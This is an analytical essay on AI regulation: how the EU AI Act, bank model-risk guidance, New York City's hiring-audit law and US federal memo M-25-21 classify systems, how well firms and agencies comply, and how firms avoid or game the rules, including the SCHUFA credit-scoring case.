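The reviewers could not classify 69 of the startups. Of the other 559, 25.4 per cent were high-risk and 26.3 per cent had only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. The remaining 48.3 per cent were low-risk, and none sold a banned system. Including the 69 unclear startups, the high-risk share is between 23 and 34 per cent, a much narrower range than in 2023. The final text may be clearer than the draft, but the two samples are too different to be sure.

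The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent doesn't hold for German AI startups. That comparison is misleading, because the Commission was estimating the share of *applications* and the institute counted *startups*, which had about four uses each. Suppose each use has a 7 per cent chance of being high-risk, independently of the others. The share of startups with at least one high-risk use would then be

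1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25 per cent.

A startup's products tend to resemble each other, so the true share of uses is probably above 7 per cent, but it could still be within the Commission's range. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, so its high-risk count is too high.

The models' vote matched the reviewers' final answer for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6 per cent. Almost all the disagreements were over the 197 startups that the models put in the high-risk tier, 55 of which the reviewers moved down. But the reviewers started from the models' answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that both were right. The institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed with each other, which would have been more useful.

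*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) also reports good results for automated sorting in the top two tiers. On generated scenarios, the F1 score was 0.87 for banned systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, where 1 means the classifier found every case and raised no false alarms. Systems with transparency duties were harder to separate from those with none, and the choice of keywords could put a scenario in either group.

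The institute used models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models would presumably interpret the law better, but they still couldn't supply facts that a company leaves off its website. For example, two companies might both advertise "smart scheduling" when one company's program plans shifts from the expected number of customers, which is probably low-risk, and the other's uses employees' personal characteristics, which may well be high-risk.

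### Whether people agree with one another

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) measured agreement directly in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. They gave eight short descriptions of AI systems to 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of whom had a legal background. Each person sorted four of the systems using the 2021 draft of the Act, and the other four with the help of a 20-question decision tree. Half the descriptions were "obvious" cases that the draft mentioned, so they had a known answer. The others were cases that earlier writers had found difficult.

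Without the tree, participants sorted 65.6 per cent of the obvious cases correctly. Those with a legal background scored 71.4 per cent and the rest 61.1 per cent. The tree raised the overall figure to 71.9 per cent, but each half of the experiment had only 32 answers on obvious cases, so the number of correct answers rose from 21 to 23.

To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

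alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and random labels give about 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

| | Draft text only | With the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

An alpha of 0.32 means participants disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would have by picking labels at random. The lawyers did better on the obvious cases, with an alpha of 0.51, but that is still well below 0.67. On the difficult cases, the tree reduced agreement.

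A system that recognises patients' emotions was supposed to be an obvious case. Nearly half the participants who used the tree thought the system posed only limited risk because it would help patients, while the others called it high-risk. Software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime was one of the difficult cases. Some lawyers considered it banned because they saw offenders as a vulnerable group, and the draft prohibited exploiting such groups.

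Hanif and colleagues conclude that the draft's criteria needed refinement. But their experiment probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The first question in the decision tree was whether a system might significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values. That encourages people to apply their own ethics, and several ethics specialists tended to call everything prohibited. Someone who first looked for the use in the Act's list might have had less trouble.

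Participants also had to choose one tier for each system, although a system can belong to two. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gasiola criticises the Commission's well-known four-tier pyramid for hiding this. Transparency duties apply alongside the other tiers, so a chatbot that assesses job applicants can be subject to both high-risk and transparency duties. Two participants who chose "high" and "limited" for the same system might therefore both have been partly right.

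Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people using the final text. They built a web tool that assigns a tier based on answers to a series of questions, and recruited 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven used the tool to classify a system from their own work while the researchers watched. These systems included one that looked for fights in live video from train carriages and another that suggested changes to legal documents. The other 67 used the tool alone.

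The researchers didn't check the answers against a correct classification, so the study has no accuracy rate, but it does show where participants had trouble. Some couldn't tell whether their software met the Act's definition of an AI system. The term "safety component" was difficult because the Act and EU machinery law define it differently. Several participants misread the questions about bans and considered how their system might be misused instead of its intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong tier.

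Participants had the most persistent difficulty with the Annex I question, for which they had to know whether any of 20 product safety laws covered their system and required an outside assessment. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with at least one question, and nine mentioned the Annex I question. In the observed group, only five of the ten people who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying a system with the tool.

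People found classification easier when their system had a clear purpose, and often struggled when it had many functions or was still in development. Annex I also matters much more to a company that makes trains than to a bank. A provider of a loan scorer avoids most of these difficulties because Annex III lists its use almost word for word. The studies suggest that people can usually sort the systems legislators had in mind, but are much less reliable when a system has several uses or is part of something else.

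### What the Commission's draft guidelines settle

Schnitzer and colleagues found that participants consulted definitions and worked examples more than any other kind of help. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, provide many of both, and the part on Annex III runs to nearly 150 pages.

Under the draft, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk tier just by involving a human. The human's role matters only as evidence that the system does something minor, such as preparatory work.

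Business loans are harder to classify. Annex III covers credit scores for individuals but not companies, and the European Commission counts sole traders as individuals even when they act in business. But the Commission says a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not evaluating an individual if it uses only business data. If a company borrows and its owner backs the loan, checking the owner's credit isn't covered either, because the company is the main beneficiary.

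These examples settle some cases but create new unclear ones. A self-employed plumber may use one bank account for van repairs and groceries. If the bank's model uses data from that account, someone has to decide whether the account contains business data. The plumber is also personally liable for the debt, so the difference between a business score and a personal one may mean little to someone refused credit.

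The draft also requires providers to classify several parts as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone. A part can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and doesn't supply results that materially influence an individual case. A tool that copies figures from payslips into a form for a loan officer may therefore be exempt. If the same tool sends the applicant's income straight to the loan scorer, it probably isn't.

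Other borderline cases depend on a system's exact function or on who uses it. The law firm William Fry reports that a system used only for pricing is not high-risk under Annex III, while one that evaluates creditworthiness is, whatever else it does. But lenders often base interest rates on the chance of default, and a high enough rate works much like a refusal. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, the draft excludes lawyers' tools from the entry on courts because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same legal research software could therefore be in different tiers depending on whether its provider sells it to judges or barristers.

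That last distinction is easy to apply, even if it looks odd. The distinction between business and personal data is harder to apply, and the European Commission acknowledges that its examples are not exhaustive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

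The final guidelines do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised to adopt them by the end of the year. Researchers could test the final text by repeating the 2024 experiment with one group using the guidelines and another using only the Act. If alpha stayed around 0.3, more examples would probably not help much.

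### Banks have to sort their models too

Process-based rules face the same problem. Before an American bank can validate its models, it has to decide which of its tools are models and how material each one is. DLA Piper says banks in Europe must apply the AI Act's categories on top of existing rules for the models they use to assess credit and monitor fraud.

The two sets of rules divide a bank's tools differently. The table applies both sets to invented examples, using the draft guidelines for the EU column and the 2026 guidance for the US column.

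| Tool | High-risk in the EU? | A model in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer for personal loans, trained on past loans | Yes | Yes |
| Similar scorer for sole traders, using only business data | No | Yes |
| Statistical forecast of withdrawals from savings accounts | No | Yes |
| Points checklist written by a credit officer | Probably not | Probably not |
| Spreadsheet that adjusts last year's defaults for expected unemployment | Probably not | Unclear |

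The American definition treats personal and business loans the same way, because it doesn't depend on who the borrower is. The spreadsheet is harder to classify. One analyst might see simple arithmetic, which the guidance leaves out, and another might see an economic theory about unemployment and debt. A spreadsheet can also grow complex without the bank noticing.

Banks must also decide what counts as one model. Suppose a bank builds a scorer for car loans and then adjusts it for credit cards. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to list a variation separately if it needed its own validation, but someone still had to judge whether it did. Two banks with identical software could therefore report different numbers of models.

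Materiality is even more a matter of judgement, because the guidance sets no scale for it. A scoring model that handles $40 million of loans is vital to a bank that lends $200 million and almost irrelevant to one that lends $40 billion. Two banks can therefore rank the same model differently without either being wrong. But this freedom also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to spot, since a bank that ranks a model too low can say its circumstances are unusual.

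The experiments on classification all concern the AI Act, so they don't show how consistently banks make these classifications. Banks have had more practice, and for years examiners could challenge their answers, but they have had little time to get used to the 2026 definition of a model. Bankers may well agree more often than the participants in the 2024 experiment did, but it would be unwise to assume so.

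### What a mistake costs

Both kinds of rule depend on sorting, but mistakes have different consequences. Gasiola describes two possible mistakes under the AI Act. A provider that puts a system in too high a tier follows stricter rules than it needs to. If it chooses too low a tier, the law fails to address the risk, and the provider may be fined.

Wrongly labelling a system high-risk can be expensive. A 2021 study for the Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, estimated that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply. The median German AI startup had raised about €1.4 million to €2.4 million in total, depending on its tier. Compliance could therefore use up a tenth or more of a startup's funding, although the simpler paperwork now available to small firms should reduce the cost.

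If a provider wrongly decides that its loan scorer is not high-risk, it may never check whether its data represent self-employed applicants. If an authority discovers the mistake two years later, the provider may have no records of how the scorer was built and may have to rebuild it to meet requirements it should have followed from the start.

Under the bank guidance, a mistake about a model's materiality usually changes how much checking the model gets. A bank that wrongly calls a loan scorer immaterial should still list and monitor it, so if 300 borrowers default instead of the expected 200, someone has a chance to notice and raise the model's ranking. The bank can also change a ranking without rebuilding anything.

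Leaving a model off the list altogether is closer to the EU's all-or-nothing mistake. If a bank regards a spreadsheet as arithmetic, nobody is assigned to back-test it, and its errors may feed into other models. The narrower 2026 definition makes such omissions more likely, though it also spares banks from validating many harmless calculations.

A bank has a financial reason to sort its models well, because it loses money when an important one fails. That incentive does little to protect applicants whom a credit-scoring model wrongly rejects. The EU's high-risk tier is meant to protect them, but a provider that classifies its model too low saves money and bears little of the harm unless an authority finds out.

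## Whether firms do what the rules require

A software company that correctly classifies its loan scorer as high-risk still has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. It can write a testing plan in an afternoon, but the tests may take months and show that the product needs rebuilding. Outsiders can see whether a firm has filed a document much more easily than whether it does what the document says, so most of the evidence on compliance with AI rules is about filing.

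### New York City's hiring law

Researchers have probably checked compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 more closely than with any other AI law. The law, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

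The auditor has to calculate impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool passes 100 of 400 men (25 per cent) and 84 of 400 women (21 per cent). The ratio for women is 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.4 complies with the city's law if it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking federal discrimination law.

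Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find these audits and notices. They trained 155 Cornell University students for an hour and gave them extra credit for searching. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

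Documents were missing for about 95 per cent of employers, but these employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, several of them lawful. An employer might not use such a tool, or might email the notice to applicants. Another might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result, which is a violation. Outsiders cannot tell these employers apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

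The researchers could count the employers that published an audit but not those that were required to, so they could not calculate a compliance rate. If 20 of the 267 employers used tools that the law covers, 14 audits would mean that 70 per cent complied, but if 200 did, the rate would be 7 per cent.

Employers have a lot of control over whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers in the study, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was outside the law.

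The study's sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that arrive after an application. They also missed at least two audits, which employers supplied in reply to the emails.

The law was only a few months old at the time, and some employers may still have been looking for an auditor, but that explanation was weaker a year later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one. According to an industry report, over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may not meet the city's definition,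 so the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure violations either.

The audits that employers do publish look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer with a bad ratio has a financial reason to do this, because a year of maximum daily fines for one violation comes to $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

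Even a published ratio can mislead, because many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity. Suppose another 200 people applied in the example above without giving their sex, and the tool passed 40 of them. If those 40 were all men and the other 160 were all women, the true selection rates would be 32 per cent for men and 15 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.47. That is the worst case, but a reader who saw only the 0.84 wouldn't know it was possible. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the audited tools could often fail the four-fifths rule, depending on the sex or ethnicity of the applicants who didn't state it.

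### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (identified as Audit Report 2024-N-6 in Cunningham and Witt 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

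The 17 potential violations are unproven, and they may involve fewer than 17 companies because one company can account for several. All 32 companies in the review had already published an audit, and the department took their names from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore provides no evidence about employers that published no audit.

The comparison between the two reviews is still the best evidence on how much enforcement matters, because the law and the companies were the same both times and only the reviewers changed. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. The department more likely found only one violation among 32 companies because it didn't look hard enough than because the companies were following the law.

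The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 line to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer. Better call handling would bring in only some of the missing complaints, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them have no reason to phone.

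Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The point about resources is reasonable, but the claim about non-compliance is hard to credit when most of the test complaints did not reach the department.

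The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that the department would not research why so few people complain, set up a way to find violations that no one has complained about, or commit to investigating all of the potential violations. Enforcement may therefore become more careful but still miss the employers that publish nothing. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

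Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law but left out its most demanding part, the bias audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell people about automated hiring tools. Cunningham and Witt note that courts may consider voluntary testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test anyway.

### Inspectors in Europe's banks

By contrast, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has checked compliance through on-site investigations. Between 2016 and 2021, its staff and national supervisors carried out 200 of these at 65 banks to review the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. *ECB’s large-scale review boosts reliability and comparability of banks’ internal models* (ECB, 2021) reports over 5,000 findings, meaning faults that a bank had to address, and an increase of €275 billion in the banks'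 risk-weighted assets.

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with each one counted at a percentage that reflects its risk. Regulators use the total to decide how much capital the bank needs, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to households at a risk weight of 40 per cent:

risk-weighted assets = €1 billion × 0.40 = €400 million

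If the bank must hold capital worth 10 per cent of that figure, it needs €40 million.

A large bank may set the weights with its own models if the supervisor approves them. If a model underestimates defaults, the weight is too low and the bank holds too little capital. The ECB's measures raised risk-weighted assets by 12 per cent for the models it examined. In the example, a 12 per cent rise would take the total to €448 million and the capital requirement to €44.8 million. The actual increase was €275 billion, so the banks must have been reporting about €2.3 trillion for these models.

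The European Central Bank's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports over 5,800 findings and classes about 30 per cent of them as severe. Some concerned models much like the loan scorer. Among the investigations that covered loans to households and small businesses, 67 per cent produced at least one severe finding about how the bank estimated the probability of default. Many of the scoring methods were poor at separating risky borrowers from safe ones.

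Validation was a common weakness. Every investigation of models for counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay, found problems with validation or governance, and 60 per cent found severe ones. These problems existed even though supervisors had approved the models and the banks had validators.

The ECB sent teams into Europe's banks to examine data and models, while New York's department mostly read websites, so the ECB's 5,800 findings don't show that the banks comply less than New York's employers. The ECB also picked the most important credit models and the topics most likely to cause problems, so the results don't describe a typical model. It acknowledges that some findings arose because the rules had been unclear or countries had interpreted them differently.

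The European Central Bank (ECB) issued or prepared 253 decisions, and 74 per cent of them limited how a bank could use a model, for example by requiring more cautious estimates. Where a fault had led a bank to hold too little capital, the ECB acted at once rather than waiting for the bank to fix the model. Most banks had more than a year to make the repairs.

Even with the same inspectors, the ECB's orders also depended on the kind of rule. Where the law let banks design their own approach, the ECB often told them to document, analyse or justify it better. It was more likely to tell a bank to change what it did where the law prescribed a method, such as how to calculate a default rate. An inspector can call a calculation wrong if the law specifies how to do it. If the law requires only a sound approach, the inspector may have to start by asking for a better explanation, which the bank can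 supply without improving the model. This pattern in the ECB's orders doesn't show which kind of rule banks obey more often.

The ECB's review is a poor guide to how well American banks follow the guidance on model risk. The European models set capital under binding law, and a bank that ignores the ECB's orders can lose permission to use them. The American guidance carries no such penalty. Incentives also differ between models. A bank saves money when its capital model underestimates risk, and some banks do underreport, but it loses money when its loan scorer underestimates risk. American banks may therefore look after their loan scorers better than the ECB's results would suggest, even with weaker supervision.

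### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The closest thing so far to a trial run of the EU's high-risk tier has taken place inside the US government. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued memo M-25-21, which requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place or stop using any system that lacked them.

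Like the EU, the memo imposes process duties that depend on how an AI system is used. But agencies, unlike firms, have no profits to protect, and they don't face fines like those in the AI Act.

USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) gives the clearest picture of one agency. It checked the Department of Agriculture against seven of the memo's requirements:

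| Requirement | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | June 2025 | Yes |
| Write a compliance plan | September 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 2025 | Yes |
| Publish a list of AI uses | Every year | Yes |
| Update internal policies | December 2025 | No |
| Write a policy on generative AI | December 2025 | No |
| Apply the minimum safeguards to high-impact AI | April 2026 | No |

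The department had a compliance plan and a published strategy, but it had not put the safeguards in place and had not produced some of the paperwork. The inspectors picked eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked for the reviews that should have determined whether they were. The department had either not carried out these reviews or not documented them. It had also put 73 of its 82 AI uses into operation without the security authorisation that its own regulations require. The inspectors finished their fieldwork in March, just before the final deadline, so the last row of the table is slightly unfair to the department.

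The department compiled the published list by asking staff once a year what AI they used, and the inspectors could not confirm that it was complete.

Federal agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI for 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). For more than 85 per cent of those already deployed, agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards. A blank field might mean that nobody tested the system, or that somebody tested it and didn't fill in the form. The 2025 lists also came before the April deadline for putting the safeguards in place.

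After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and the Department of Labor said it had stopped any use that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its own list showed that monitoring was unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update and did not reply.

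A full set of answers may not show that a department manages risk well, because it can document every system on its list while its employees do riskier things with a general chatbot. FedScoop reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general has criticised the department for "insufficient risk management practices" around AI chat tools that staff use in high-impact ways. The department's leaders had wanted staff to get the tools quickly.

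Some agencies complied by reclassifying their AI uses. The Department of Energy decided that its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, were not high-impact. That may well be right, since an office assistant rarely makes decisions about people's rights. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes more worrying cases. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", a stage that can exempt a system from the safeguards, although Homeland Security's own list showed the tool as operational since September 2025.

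Homeland Security moved systems out of the high-impact category, but it also added an airport screening tool to it and retired a system that scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond. Of the uses Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 175 kept their high-risk status and 32 lost it. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

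The phrase "principal basis" causes much the same trouble as New York's test of how heavily an employer weighs a score. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision and the AI's output is not its principal basis. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can have a large effect on who gets hired without being subject to the safeguards.

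The personnel office's reasoning is sound if officials review each case. But an official with 300 applications and a ranked list from the software may read only the top 20, in which case the software has in effect rejected the other 280. An inspector could detect this by watching officials work or checking how often they depart from the ranking, but few of the agencies' forms would show it.

Disputes over whether a system is high-impact can also stay hidden for a long time. The Small Business Administration was testing a system to flag possibly fraudulent pandemic loans, which its managers said was not high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general disagreed and found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The system was not on the agency's public list. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated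 AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency had no list for 2021 to 2024.

Stronger enforcement would expose more of these cases, but an inspector still has to apply the definition in the rule. Wright and colleagues would therefore change New York's law to require an audit of any tool that reduces job seekers' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. An inspector could check whether a tool does this by looking at the software. The change would also cover some tools that hardly affect anyone's chances, which seems acceptable when the duty is one audit a year. It would be harder to justify for a duty as expensive as the EU's high-risk requirements.

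### The EU's bans and developers' safety frameworks

Two of the most prominent sets of AI rules have produced much less evidence. The EU's first eight bans have applied since February 2025, and fines have been possible since that August, but nobody seems to have measured how well firms obey them. A ban doesn't require a firm to publish anything, so researchers have no documents to count, and a company that switched off its emotion recognition software in January 2025 without announcing it would leave little trace.

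The German study that found no banned systems among 559 startups is mildly encouraging. But it relied on what the companies advertised, and a company that knows its product is illegal is unlikely to describe it accurately on its website. Few fines wouldn't show that firms comply either, because many countries were late to appoint the authorities that enforce the Act.

The bans should at least be easier to enforce than New York's law once somebody investigates. An inspector who visits a call centre can find out whether software is reading the staff's emotions without having to establish how much weight a manager gives the result.

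SB 53 requires large frontier developers both to publish a safety framework and to follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about whether they do. Anyone can check that a framework is online, but it is harder to check that the developer follows it. If a framework promises that the company will test each new model before release for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the public can read the company's summary of the results, but can't tell from it how long the testers had or whether their findings would have delayed the release.

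A regulator could apply the 2011 bank guidance's test of whether validators' findings change anything. It could ask a developer for every case in which its framework led it to delay a release, restrict a model or do more work on safeguards. If there were none, the developer's models might be very safe, but the regulator would have good reason to look at the test records.

The EU's AI Office is better placed than the public to check whether firms follow the rules, because it receives their reports before models are released and can now evaluate the models itself. California has no routine outside check on whether firms comply.

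Following a framework also helps only with the risks that the law and the framework cover. A company could have an accident like the Hugging Face break-in and still comply with SB 53's disclosure duties.

Under Illinois's audit requirement, developers will choose and pay their auditors, as employers do in New York City. Illinois will need staff who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, since the city's department missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff found in published audits.

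## How firms avoid or game each kind of rule

An employer that never commissions a required bias audit is negligent, or is betting that nobody will notice. A more careful firm arranges its business so that the rule doesn't apply, or completes every required step and still gets the answer it wants, so it might well pass an inspection.

The method depends mostly on how the legislator wrote the rule. If a use triggers it, the cheapest move is to change the description of the use. If the duty is a process, the firm can follow the process and bend the result. (A developer facing a compute threshold can simply train its models to stay under it.)

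### Changing the description of a use

A software company that sells the loan scorer to banks could try to avoid the AI Act's high-risk requirements by renaming the product "household budget insights". The same software would then estimate how much a person can afford to repay each month, and the manual would not mention lending.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to stop providers from avoiding the rules for high-risk AI just by excluding high-risk uses in the manual. Ruling out those uses in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose examples or sales pitch promote them. The limits on use have to be concrete and consistent across all the company's materials. If the company presents its software as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude lending, the Commission will treat lending as one of the software's purposes.

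A careful company could still sell budgeting software without mentioning loans and leave banks to work out that they can use it for lending decisions. The Act then shifts the duties to the bank, because a customer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can become its provider. This closes the loophole in principle, but the bank would have to document how another company built the software, including training data it may never have seen. A bank that doesn't realise it has become a provider won't carry out these duties.

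The company could also claim that its software only prepares a decision that a human makes, or split the work with another firm so that neither appears to make an automated decision. A German credit agency combined both arguments in its defence before the EU's highest court.

### SCHUFA's credit scores

SCHUFA is a private company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group did. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerns a woman, OQ, whom a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong.

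SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad description of its method. It would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

That last point mattered because of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a firm makes such a decision, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

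The rule works badly when two firms share the work:

| | SCHUFA | The lender |
|---|---|---|
| Was its part automated? | Yes | Arguably not, if an employee signed off |
| Did it make a decision? | Not according to SCHUFA | Yes |
| Could it explain the score? | Yes, but on its own account it had no duty to | Generally not, because it lacked the information |

OQ therefore couldn't get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA probably didn't set up its business for this purpose, since credit agencies sold scores to lenders long before the GDPR. But any firm that wanted to escape Article 22 could have copied the arrangement.

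The Court closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score is too low, so the score also affected people significantly. A credit agency therefore makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The Court reasoned that firms could circumvent Article 22 if the score were treated as only preparatory.

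SCHUFA then needed one of the three exceptions. German law has a provision on scoring, but the German court seriously doubted that it qualified, because the provision regulates how firms use scores, not how agencies produce them.

OQ waited more than five years for a ruling. She complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the Court ruled in December 2023. Whether the ruling applies also depends on how lenders use the scores. If a lender could show that it often approved people with low scores, the agency might argue that its score was not a decision in that lender's case. New York's hiring law has the same weakness, because its coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's output.

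### Whether Article 6(3) invites the same move

SCHUFA's defence closely resembles one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the AI Act for systems that only do preparatory work. The Commission's original draft had no such exemption. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* objected to the exemption while legislators were negotiating the text.

SCHUFA itself could not use the exemption, because it doesn't cover profiling. For credit scoring, at least, the legislators closed the gap in advance.

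Firms are more tempted when their products come close to evaluating people without giving them a score. For example, a tool might read a loan application and write a memo for the loan officer. A basic version lists the applicant's income and debts. A better one adds that the income "has been irregular", and the most expensive one suggests refusing the loan.

The European Commission wants providers to interpret the exemption narrowly. On its reading, a tool goes beyond a narrow procedural task if it ranks information or labels it as more or less useful, and beyond preparatory work if it makes a specific recommendation or evaluates the case. The expensive version of the memo tool is then clearly high-risk, and the basic one could be exempt. A provider that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties would probably sell the middle version and argue that irregular income is a fact about bank statements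 rather than a judgement about a person. A busy loan officer might still treat a mention of irregular income as a recommendation.

The same problem affects the exemption for improving work a human has already finished. The Commission says an improvement must not change the legal or economic position of the people concerned. Software that corrects the grammar of a refusal letter meets that condition. But if software flags contradictions in an officer's assessment and the officer then changes the decision, the provider can still say the software only checked quality, which the Commission gives as an example of an acceptable use.

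A provider that claims an exemption must write down the system's purpose, why it is on the Annex III list, which condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone. The Commission says there is no separate test of the system's actual risk, so if the system meets one of the four conditions, the law may treat it as posing no significant risk even though some risks remain. The exemption therefore depends on how the provider describes the task, and a competent lawyer could write a plausible description for many borderline products.

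Registration is supposed to discourage abuse. When the Commission proposed abolishing it for exempt systems, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* warned that the public could not find out which providers had exempted themselves, and that these providers could undercut more responsible competitors. Legislators kept the duty, describing it in the amending regulation as "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

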